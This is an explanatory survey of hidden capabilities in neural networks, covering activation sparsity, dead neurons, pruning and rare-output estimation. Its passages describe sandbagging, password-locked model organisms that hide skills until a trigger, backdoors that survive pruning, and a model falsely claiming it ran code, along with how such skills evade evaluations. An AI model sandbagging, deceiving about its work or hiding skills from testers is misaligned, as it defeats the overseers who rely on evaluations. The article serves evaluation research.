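# Hidden capabilities in rarely activated parts of neural networks

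## What it means for a skill to sit in a rarely used part of a network

A latent capability of a neural network is an ability that its weights already support but its default behaviour does not show. Latent capabilities matter mostly because developers and regulators judge AI models by testing them. A model that fails a test of computer hacking may be unable to hack, or it may hack quite well under a prompt that nobody tried. The hidden skill could sit in neurons that the test never activated, as people who worry about such skills often imagine. It could just as well sit in parts of the network that run on every input, with a later part keeping the result out of the answer. The two arrangements can produce exactly the same outputs, and a tool that finds one can miss the other completely.

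### The parts of a network

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in stages called layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron does one small calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The value that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer at once, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write the step as

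*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ₋₁ holds the activations of the layer before, *w*ᵢ the weights, *b*ᵢ the biases, and φ is the fixed function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active on an input if its output is above zero, and dormant if its output is zero. In a language model the inputs stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

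Training sets the weights (also called parameters), which then stay the same for every input, while activations are recomputed each time. A weight is therefore idle only in the sense that the activation it multiplies is zero for a given input. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, such as adding two numbers.

Much of the evidence about hidden skills comes from altering networks. Pruning permanently removes weights, neurons or larger parts judged unimportant. Ablation switches off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. A mixture of experts is an architecture rather than an alteration. Each layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned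 function called the router sends each token through only a few of them.

### Capability and test performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it on a particular occasion. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give the example of a bilingual person who mostly speaks one of their two languages. Measuring their ability in the other language requires getting them to use it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the distinction to machine learning. On their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and not just by coincidence. They imagine a prompt that tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer,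 but this is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so on their view a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model. Research on hidden skills needs a looser standard, because much of it involves changing weights. In the looser sense, a capability is a task that a model can do under some input or after some small change to it, whether or not it does the task by default. The change must be small because, with enough further training, a large model can learn skills it never had, and its success would then not be evidence that it had the skill before. Elicitation is any method that tries to bring out a model's best performance, such as better prompts or fine-tuning.

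There is little doubt that a gap can exist between a network's capability and its performance. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for the missing combination, a small blue circle. With ordinary prompts, some training runs began to succeed after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers added a component for "blue" to the model's internal state, every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps. These were toy models, though a similar gap appeared in generators trained on photographs of faces.

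Later work has found the gap in large language models. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions on which a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate when scoring them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it given the text that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models when the study was done, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (reasoning before answering). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not directly know. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer four differently worded questions correctly, two of them with the relation reversed, each in more than half of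 its gradable responses. Some of the gap therefore consists of facts that the models recalled inconsistently.

### Three explanations for a failed test

When a model fails a sound test, the skill may be *absent*, meaning that no circuit in the weights performs the task. It may be *unreached*, meaning that a circuit for it exists in neurons or experts that the test's inputs do not activate. Or it may be *blocked*, meaning that the circuit runs on the test's inputs but another component keeps its result from reaching the output.

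A skill can be blocked for harmless reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that cannot reply in the format a test requires but still assign higher probability to the right completion. A more worrying case is sandbagging, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

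Calderon and colleagues' title distinguishes knowledge that a model lacks (empty shelves) from knowledge that it holds but fails to retrieve (lost keys). Their method looks only at the model's answers, so it cannot show whether the knowledge it fails to retrieve is unreached or blocked. Telling these apart requires examining the network's internals, and the reason is easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand.

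### Two toy networks that add

Both networks receive two whole numbers *x* and *y*, each between 10 and 99, and a trigger *t* that is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary test is 1,000 sums without the trigger.

Network A has a single hidden neuron, *h*, and outputs its value:

*h* = ReLU(*x* + *y* + 200*t* − 200)

Without the trigger, 23 and 34 give 57 − 200 = −143, which the ReLU turns into zero. The largest possible sum is 198, so the neuron never fires on the ordinary test. The trigger adds 200, which cancels the −200, so the output is 57.

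Network B has two hidden neurons, an adder *h* and a blocker *k*, which feed an output unit:

*h* = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

*k* = ReLU(1 − *t*)

output = ReLU(*h* − 200*k*)

Here the adder reaches 57 whether or not the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the blocker is 1 and subtracts 200, so the output is zero. When the trigger is present, the blocker falls to zero and the output is 57.

Networks A and B both score zero on the ordinary test and 100% with the trigger. They give the same output for every allowed input, so no one could tell them apart by prompting.

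**Activation counts.** If an investigator records which neurons fire during the ordinary test, A's adder fires on none of the 1,000 sums. In B, both neurons fire on every sum, so the counts show nothing unusual. A's zero count suggests a hidden skill but doesn't prove one, since a broken neuron that never fires on any input would also have a count of zero.

**Pruning idle neurons** deletes the adder in A. The ordinary score stays at zero, so the test doesn't detect the loss, but the trigger no longer works. B has no idle neurons to prune, so its triggered skill survives. Ablating B's busy blocker raises the ordinary score from zero to 100%.

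**Forced activation.** Holding A's neuron at a fixed value doesn't recover the skill. If the neuron is fixed at 57, A answers 57 to every sum and is right only by the coincidence Harding and Sharadin describe. The investigator has to leave the neuron's inputs connected and add 200 to its total, which lifts it over its threshold. A then answers every ordinary sum correctly. In B, which has no idle neuron to activate, the investigator can instead set the blocker to zero, the value it takes when the trigger is present.

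**A small weight change.** In A, changing the bias from −200 to 0 makes the network add on ordinary inputs, but it also spoils the answers when the trigger is present. In B, changing the blocker's outgoing weight from −200 to 0 makes the network add. Each repair changes only one number, so the ease of the repair does not reveal where the skill was. The toy networks also make this method look better than it is, for two reasons. First, addition needs only two weights at this scale, so even a network with no adder would be quick to fix, whereas a real skill in a large model may involve a great many weights. Second, ordinary training in effect tests slight changes to the weights, and a ReLU well below zero still outputs zero after a slight change, so training can miss a small repair that exists.

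Both toy networks have real counterparts. Liu and colleagues studied backdoors, which are misbehaviours that a malicious trainer plants in a network and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They found neurons in image and speech networks that were dormant on clean inputs and fired on triggered ones, as in Network A. They pruned neurons in order of average activation, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. The trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network, but only from 98% to 35% in one for traffic signs. They then built backdoored networks that used the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs, and pruning the idle neurons was no longer enough to remove the backdoor.

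Researchers have built language models similar to Network B by training them to show a skill only when a password is in the prompt. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that such a lock works like a gate: accuracy stays low until one internal quantity passes a threshold, then rises steeply. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) compares that quantity to a sticky note on an exam sheet. Early layers write "sandbag" on the note, and a later layer reads it while settling on an answer. This differs slightly from the toy network, where the sum is complete before the blocker acts. In Tan and colleagues' account, the note influences the choice of answer itself, so a real lock may misdirect a working computation rather than hold back a finished result.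 One kind of lock they built did not behave like a single gate. It changed the model's whole internal state across many layers, and correcting the note at any one layer failed to unlock the skill. Because researchers created all these locks on purpose, they show that blocking is possible but not how often it arises on its own.

### Four meanings of "rarely used"

Much loose talk about unused parts of networks runs together small weights, seldom-firing neurons, seldom-chosen experts and seldom-seen inputs.

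A small weight is near zero, so one can spot it without running the model, but a weight's size is a poor guide to how often the network uses it. In Network B, the weights that do the adding are both 1 and the weight that blocks the answer is −200. Pruning the smallest weights first would destroy the addition and keep the gate, even though the adder fires on every input.

Whether a neuron rarely fires depends on the inputs and on the definition of firing. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) counts a neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeds a small threshold. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) instead uses a significant departure from the neuron's average, and notes that there is no consensus on what is significant. The choice of threshold can also change the result. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), raising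 it from 0.01 to 1.0 reduced the difference in one neuron's firing rate between groups of tokens from 96 percentage points to 23.

The router determines how often an expert is used. When it doesn't select an expert for a token, that expert's neurons don't run on that token. They might fire constantly if the expert were selected, so an expert's low use is not evidence that its neurons rarely fire when they do run.

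A network can process rare inputs with the same neurons it uses for common ones. For example, two networks might encounter a trigger equally rarely, but only one might have a neuron dedicated to it. There is some evidence of dedicated parts in real models. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found groups of neurons that matter for predicting rare tokens and tend to activate together. Models can also store obscure facts that they have trouble recalling. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

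### What each explanation predicts

To test the prediction that pruning destroys a hidden skill, an investigator must already know an input that brings the skill out, and no such input is known for a skill nobody has found. Fine-tuning doesn't require a known trigger, but it mainly separates absent skills from the other two kinds.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models while updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was known to claim under certain prompts that it had run code when it had not. For that behaviour, updating 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of updating all of them, but it produced none of the effect for two behaviours that an extensive prompt search had failed to find. This difference between the behaviours disappeared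 when all the weights were updated. The study measured tendencies in models already capable of the behaviours, so applying the results to skills is an inference.

In the table, "idle" means idle on the test's inputs, and "trigger" means any input known to bring the skill out.

| Explanation | Pruning idle parts | Forced activation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No skill to lose | Nothing brings the skill out | Needs many examples or large weight changes |
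| Unreached | Skill disappears even with the trigger; test score barely moves | Waking the idle parts brings the skill out | A small change can suffice |
| Blocked | Skill survives with the trigger | Waking idle parts does little; resetting the gate brings the skill out | A small change can suffice |

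## How often parts of a network fire, and how much of it a test exercises

In Network A, the hidden skill sat in a neuron that stayed silent throughout the ordinary test. Large language models have many neurons that are almost inactive on a given token, and some models have neurons that stay silent over millions of tokens. The numbers vary widely with the model, the text sampled and the definition of silence.

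### Activity on a single token

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is at or near zero on a given input. It is easy to measure in networks that use ReLU, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which rarely output an exact zero, so researchers have to decide how small an activation must be to count as inactive.

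In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept 99% of its average score on nine benchmarks. The limit was 50% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 74% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Each neuron's activation in these models is the product of two numbers, and these limits are for zeroing the product. When the researchers instead zeroed only one of the two factors in the larger model, the limit was 53% for one factor and 42% for the other. In the version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the limit for the product was 84%.

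Different tokens use different neurons, so a sparsity of 74% does not mean that three quarters of the neurons are unused. If every neuron were active on a random 26% of tokens, 99.8% of them would have fired at least once within 20 tokens. Real neurons fire much less evenly. Park, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, examined one expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,048 samples of text. They masked the weakest 95% of activations and counted the rest. Of the expert's 512 neurons, 284 were never active, while a few were active more than 2,000 times, against an average of 235. But "never active" here means never among the strongest 5%, so the 284 could include neurons with a small output on every token.

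### Neurons that never fire

The best-known count of dead neurons, meaning neurons that never fire on a large sample, comes from Meta's OPT models, an older family that uses the ReLU. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran these models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, court opinions, mathematics, code and other text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

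*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in the newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and gives their use of the SiLU activation function as a likely reason. Since SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, part of the difference from older models may come from how dead neurons are counted.

The training method also affects how many neurons die. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found dead neurons in models trained with Muon, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns training errors into weight changes). Muon adjusts a layer's weight matrix as a whole and can give some neurons much smaller updates than others. A neuron with small updates contributes less, so it receives less training signal and eventually stops contributing. The researchers also found dead neurons in every publicly available Muon-trained model they inspected, concentrated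 in the early layers. Their optimizer evens out the updates and prevented neuron death in all their experiments. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than one trained with Muon. This fits the view that the dead neurons were wasted capacity, though the optimizer has other effects that may account for some of the gain.

Some developers train for sparsity because inactive neurons save computation. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), more than 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended setting, meaning they were silent for one training step, or about a million tokens. Voita and colleagues used a sample 20 times as long. A neuron that fires about once in 5 million tokens would have an 82% chance of being counted as dead in the shorter sample, but only a 2% chance in the longer one.

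Which parts of a network are less active depends on how activity is defined. In *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based measure that counts a weight as active if it has a large effect on the output. For inputs from a single domain, they found dense activity in the early layers and sparse activity in the deep ones, roughly the reverse of the pattern in OPT. Activity in the deep layers also varied more between domains. A test confined to one subject therefore probably exercises less of the deep layers than of the early ones.

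### Neurons and features for rare things

Many neurons that seldom fire have an ordinary function unrelated to any hidden capability. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 token detectors in the largest OPT model. Each of these neurons fires when the current token is one of a few variants of a word, such as "weather" and "Weather", and is inactive on almost all other text. Over 80% of them also make the model less likely to repeat the word they detect.

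*Emergent Specialization* identified neurons for rare tokens by their effect on predictions, not by their firing rate. The researchers fixed each neuron in the last layer of Pythia models at its average value and measured how much the model's predictions of rare words changed. About 1.7% of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect, while 87% had almost none. A neuron that strongly affects predictions of rare words can also fire on common ones, so these results don't show that rare knowledge is stored in rarely active neurons.

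Single neurons are also awkward units to count, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, called features, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = S(*W*ₑ*x*), *W*_d *f* ≈ *x*

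Here *W*ₑ and *W*_d are the encoder's and decoder's weights, and S sets all but a few features to zero, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest. Because so few features can be on at once, each tends to represent one recognisable thing.

Autoencoders also have dead features, and how many depends largely on how researchers train them. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes autoencoders with 9,216 features, trained on a Gemini model's numerical summaries of texts. When 64 features could be active at once, 29% were dead, and when 256 could be, 4% were. Adding a training term that brings dead features into use reduced the 29% to 0.4%. The Gemini model was the same throughout, so these percentages describe the autoencoder. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found death rates from under 5% to over 95% across models of language,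 images, proteins and genomes, but every language model in the study had at least one training setting that left no dead features.

Counts over a single batch of text often label rare but meaningful features as dead, so *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens. However, if a skill's neurons never fire on the autoencoder's training text, the autoencoder cannot learn a feature for that skill, however long the window is.

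### The Model Utilization Index

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, tried to turn activity counts into an evaluation tool. Their Model Utilization Index (MUI) is the share of a network that a test puts to use. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each token of an answer, score every neuron by how strongly its output pushes the model towards that token.
2. In each layer, keep a fixed top percentage of neurons.
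3. Pool the neurons kept for all tokens and all questions, counting each neuron once.
4. Divide by the total number of neurons.

If a model has 100,000 neurons and 12,000 of them meet the threshold for being counted at least once during the test, its Model Utilization Index (MUI) is 12%. A second version counts sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons.

Cao and colleagues argue that a stronger model needs less of itself to do the same work. They pooled six benchmarks, compared eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and fitted the curve

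MUI = −3.534 ln *P* + 26.049

where *P* is accuracy in percent. The curve gives an MUI of 12.2% at 50% accuracy and 9.8% at 100%. They conclude that if two models have the same score, the one with the lower MUI is probably more capable. They also treat a score that rises together with MUI as a possible sign that test questions leaked into the training data, and a rising MUI during training as a warning that other abilities may be getting worse. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 specialised for programming, fits the warning: it had a higher MUI than Llama 2 on both programming and mathematics, but scored better only on programming. For test design, they recommend questions that raise a given model's MUI, since these exercise more of it.

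The last idea is the most useful one for finding untested parts, but the index is an unreliable measure of coverage. Step 2 keeps the same number of neurons for every token, however many contributed, so MUI mostly measures how much the top neurons vary from token to token. Longer answers also give more chances to add new neurons. A neuron outside the count may have been active on every question but ranked just below the cutoff, so an MUI of 10% is not evidence that 90% of the network went untested. The curve is based on only eight models, and it cannot hold at very low accuracy, where it rises without limit even though a share cannot exceed 100%. Cao and colleagues caution that the 9.8% minimum may be imprecise and that the index depends on current interpretability methods.

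### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a skill's pathway fires on 1 prompt in 10,000. A single test question misses it with probability 0.9999, so 1,000 independent questions all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

| How often the pathway fires | Chance that 1,000 questions all miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of a hit | Expected firings in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
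| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

Usually an evaluator knows only that a test found nothing, and has to work out how high the true rate *p* could be. The highest rate compatible with *n* clean trials, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the evaluator would need a million clean trials to lower the bound to three occurrences per million uses.

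The same rule applies to neurons, but only roughly, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A neuron that never fired on Voita and colleagues' 20 million tokens could still fire up to about 150 times in a billion similar tokens.

The bound holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If a skill appears only after a password, even a billion test questions without the password will never trigger it, but a user who knows the password can trigger it every time. Near-copies of one question also count for less than the same number of independent questions. The evaluator must also be able to see the event. A blocked skill, like the one in Network B, runs on every question but leaves no sign in the answers, so a larger test of the same kind doesn't help.

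The outputs of most deployed models also depend on chance, because the models pick their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. These figures mostly reflect the models' willingness to give harmful answers, but a test that asks each question once could similarly miss a skill that a model rarely shows.

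### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The rarer an output is, the more random samples it takes to estimate its probability, so several groups have looked for methods that need fewer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on models with one, two and four layers, drawing each input token independently from a known distribution. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction, using only about 65,000 runs of the model. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4 billion samples.

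One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the altered sample as in the original distribution, it counts for only a thousandth as much when it produces the rare output. The other family, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations instead of searching for inputs that produce the rare output. The better of its two variants splits the final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them. This turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. Both families beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

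This ranking is not very reassuring for hidden skills, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, and a good password makes them practically impossible to find. Extrapolation doesn't need to find those inputs, but it works only if ordinary activations contain some hint of the rare event. Network A's output is zero on every ordinary sum, so recombining those outputs also gives zero.

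Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros by using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. For example, five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the method that overestimates can still be the better choice.

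Work on full-sized models is somewhat less general. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a fixed request by importance sampling, using an altered copy of the model that gives that answer more often. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This method requires knowing which behaviour to look for, and its estimates are fragile because harmless rewording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

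Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast rare behaviours in a much larger deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* that it produces a given behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. They convert this to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ increases. They extend this line to predict the highest *p* in a set of queries far larger than the test.

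Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with up to 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these forecasts were for the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation to measure than the usefulness of whole answers. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test already reaches the region where the straight line holds. A skill that appears only when the query contains a password breaks both assumptions, so forecasting is much better suited to behaviour that ordinary queries bring out weakly and a few bring out strongly.

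### Does a silent neuron hide a skill?

A neuron that fires on none of 20 million tokens could be useless, like the neurons that Muon stops training. It could be specialised for something harmless but rare, which Voita and colleagues do not rule out for the dead neurons they found. It could also be redundant because other neurons do the same job. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* cites a 2020 finding that language models could keep 97% of their accuracy while using 10% of their neurons. Finally, the neuron could hold a skill that no test has triggered.

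Knowing that a neuron stayed silent during a test does little to show whether it is unused or carries a hidden skill. A single layer of the largest OPT model can have roughly 25,000 dead neurons, and if one of them carried a hidden skill, its firing count would look like all the others. Llama and Qwen models have few dead neurons, but a skill in them could still be blocked, or could depend on an unusual combination of neurons that each fire often. Firing counts are most useful for narrowing the search when there is some other reason to suspect a hidden skill, such as a known trigger that activates neurons that are silent on ordinary text.

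## What is lost when little-used weights are pruned

Pruning experiments test what a network loses without its rarely active parts by removing weights and measuring which skills get worse. This is a more direct test than firing counts, which only show which parts were active on a sample of text. Most of the evidence comes from developers who wanted smaller, cheaper models and were not looking for hidden skills.

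### How pruning methods rank weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, ranks weights by size alone. The weight from input *j* to neuron *i* gets the score

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ|

and the lowest-scoring weights go first. The idea is that a neuron almost ignores an input whose weight is close to zero. But a small weight can still have a large effect if its input is large, and in big language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than typical ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a score called Wanda, which also takes the input into account:

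*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂

Here ‖*X*ⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input *j*, the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token in a calibration set. It measures how strong the input is across that set, which is a sample of text used to estimate the importance of weights. Wanda removes the same share of incoming weights from every neuron, so each weight is ranked only against others that feed the same neuron.

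Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights and we must prune two of them. We have two calibration sets, one with four tokens of prose and the other with four tokens of code. The first input is 0 on every prose token and 3 on every code token, while the other inputs behave the same on both sets.

| Weight | Size | Input on each prose token | Norm on prose | Wanda score on prose | Wanda score on code |
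|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weights 0.5 and 0.1 and keeps 2.0 and −0.9. Wanda removes 2.0 and −0.9 when it uses the prose sample, and −0.9 and 0.5 when it uses the code sample. With the prose sample, Wanda gives a score of zero to any weight that matters only for code, however large the weight is.

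The calibration set can determine whether pruning deletes a skill or unlocks it. In Network B, the output unit has a weight of 1 from the adder and −200 from the blocker. If the calibration set contains only ordinary sums, the blocker outputs 1 and the adder's root-mean-square output is about 115, so the blocker's weight has the higher Wanda score. Pruning half of the output unit's weights then removes the adder's weight, and the network can no longer add. If every calibration sum includes the trigger, the blocker outputs 0 and its weight scores zero. Pruning then removes the blocker's weight instead, and the network adds on ordinary sums too.

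Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 samples of web text. The intact 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 60.0% on seven tests. With half its weights removed, it averaged 54.2% using Wanda and 46.9% using magnitude pruning. Removing half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with Wanda lowered its average only from 67.1% to 67.0%. Those weights were evidently unnecessary for the seven tests, but they may have been needed for other tasks.

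Preserving harder skills seems to require harder calibration text. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) defines a problem as hard for a model if the unpruned model solves it in at most half of its attempts. Calibrating on hard problems instead of easy ones improved pruned models by 6.3% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and by 8.6% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. On easier mathematics tests, easy calibration problems already worked well.

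### Small weights and hard tasks

Early work suggested that many small weights were dispensable. In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) removed between 10% and 90% of the weights of BERT, an early Google language model, starting with the smallest. They then continued its general training for a while and fine-tuned it on five language tasks. Removing the smallest 30–40% of weights made almost no difference. Accuracy was about 87% for the intact model, 86.7% without the smallest 40% and 81.2% without a random 40%, so the small weights were less important than average.

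Heavier pruning did more damage, and Gordon and colleagues tested whether the cause was lost information or lost capacity to learn. In a second version of the experiment, they set the same weights to zero but let them change during fine-tuning. With 60% of the weights affected, the two versions scored almost the same, so lost information explains most of the damage at that level. The damage also varied by task. Resetting 80% of the weights lowered scores by 1.3 points on spotting duplicate questions and by 10.6 points on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. However, the first task had 363,000 training examples and the second had 8,500, so fine-tuning may have replaced more of the lost information in the first.

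Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined whether pruning harms performance on some images more than others within a single task. They trained groups of image classifiers with and without pruning and identified the images on which the two groups' most common predictions differed. Overall accuracy could stay nearly the same while the pruned networks got a small set of images wrong. Those images tended to be unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, and pruning disproportionately reduced accuracy on types of image that were rare in the training data.

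Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023) claimed more generally, in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, that small weights look useless on easy tasks but hold knowledge that hard tasks need. The title refers to stretches of DNA that biologists once thought had no function. The main experiment compares two copies of a pretrained model. In "dense transfer", the researchers fine-tune the whole model on a task. In "sparse transfer", they delete the smallest weights, then fine-tune the rest with the same recipe, keeping the deleted weights at zero. The ratio of the sparse copy's score to the dense copy's score measures how much performance remains without the small weights.

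They varied difficulty within a task in several ways:

- **Less training data.** With 70% or more of a task's fine-tuning data, models could lose 30–50% of their weights without getting worse. With 10% or 25% of the data, the limit was 20%.
- **Less common languages.** For translation between languages with little training data, deleting just 5% of the weights caused a noticeable drop.
- **No source text.** A chatbot answering trivia questions with the evidence in front of it could also lose 30–50% of its weights. Answering from memory got worse after a loss of 5–10%.

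To compare different tasks, Yin and colleagues defined difficulty as the gap between human and model scores, divided by the human score. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, people scored 93.6% and the model 84.3%, which gives a difficulty of 9.9%. Spotting duplicate questions had a difficulty of −14.2%, because the model did better than people. The model again tolerated less pruning on harder tasks.

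Yin and colleagues then let the deleted weights grow back during fine-tuning, but this did not repair the damage. Keeping the small weights at their original values, without training them, worked much better. Fine-tuning could leave 90% of the weights unchanged on easier tasks, and up to 70% on harder ones, without hurting performance. This agrees with Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that pruning does more harm by erasing the weights' values than by leaving fewer weights to train.

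The study is good evidence that pruning tolerance on easy tasks poorly predicts tolerance on hard ones, but much weaker evidence that hard skills are concentrated in small weights. Hard tasks may depend on more of the network, including large weights, and the experiments do not rule this out because they only deleted small ones. Limiting the fine-tuning data also makes a task harder to learn without making it more complex. And, as Network B showed, a small weight need not be rarely used.

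### Uneven losses in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that pruning harms performance more on demanding tasks. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that the same pruning method caused mild losses on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, and sharp losses on GSM8K, where it must write solutions to school mathematics problems. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten models, almost all of which collapsed on question answering once pruning passed 40–50%, although larger models could be pruned further before this happened. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that removing half the weights made large reasoning models unusable. Removing the same share from LLaMA-2 had had almost no effect on simpler tests.

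A problem's difficulty is hard to separate from how reliably the model solved it before pruning. Song and Zheng (2026) controlled for this in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* by taking 28 programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved on every attempt. They divided the problems by the length of the intact model's answers and cut the width of the model's neuron layers by 30%. Accuracy fell to 65.0% on the problems with shorter answers and to 29.9% on those with longer answers. Pruning therefore did much more damage on some problems than on others, even though the intact model had solved them all reliably. The groups are small, and long answers may reflect several kinds of difficulty, but the same pattern appeared on an easier programming test and in a second model.

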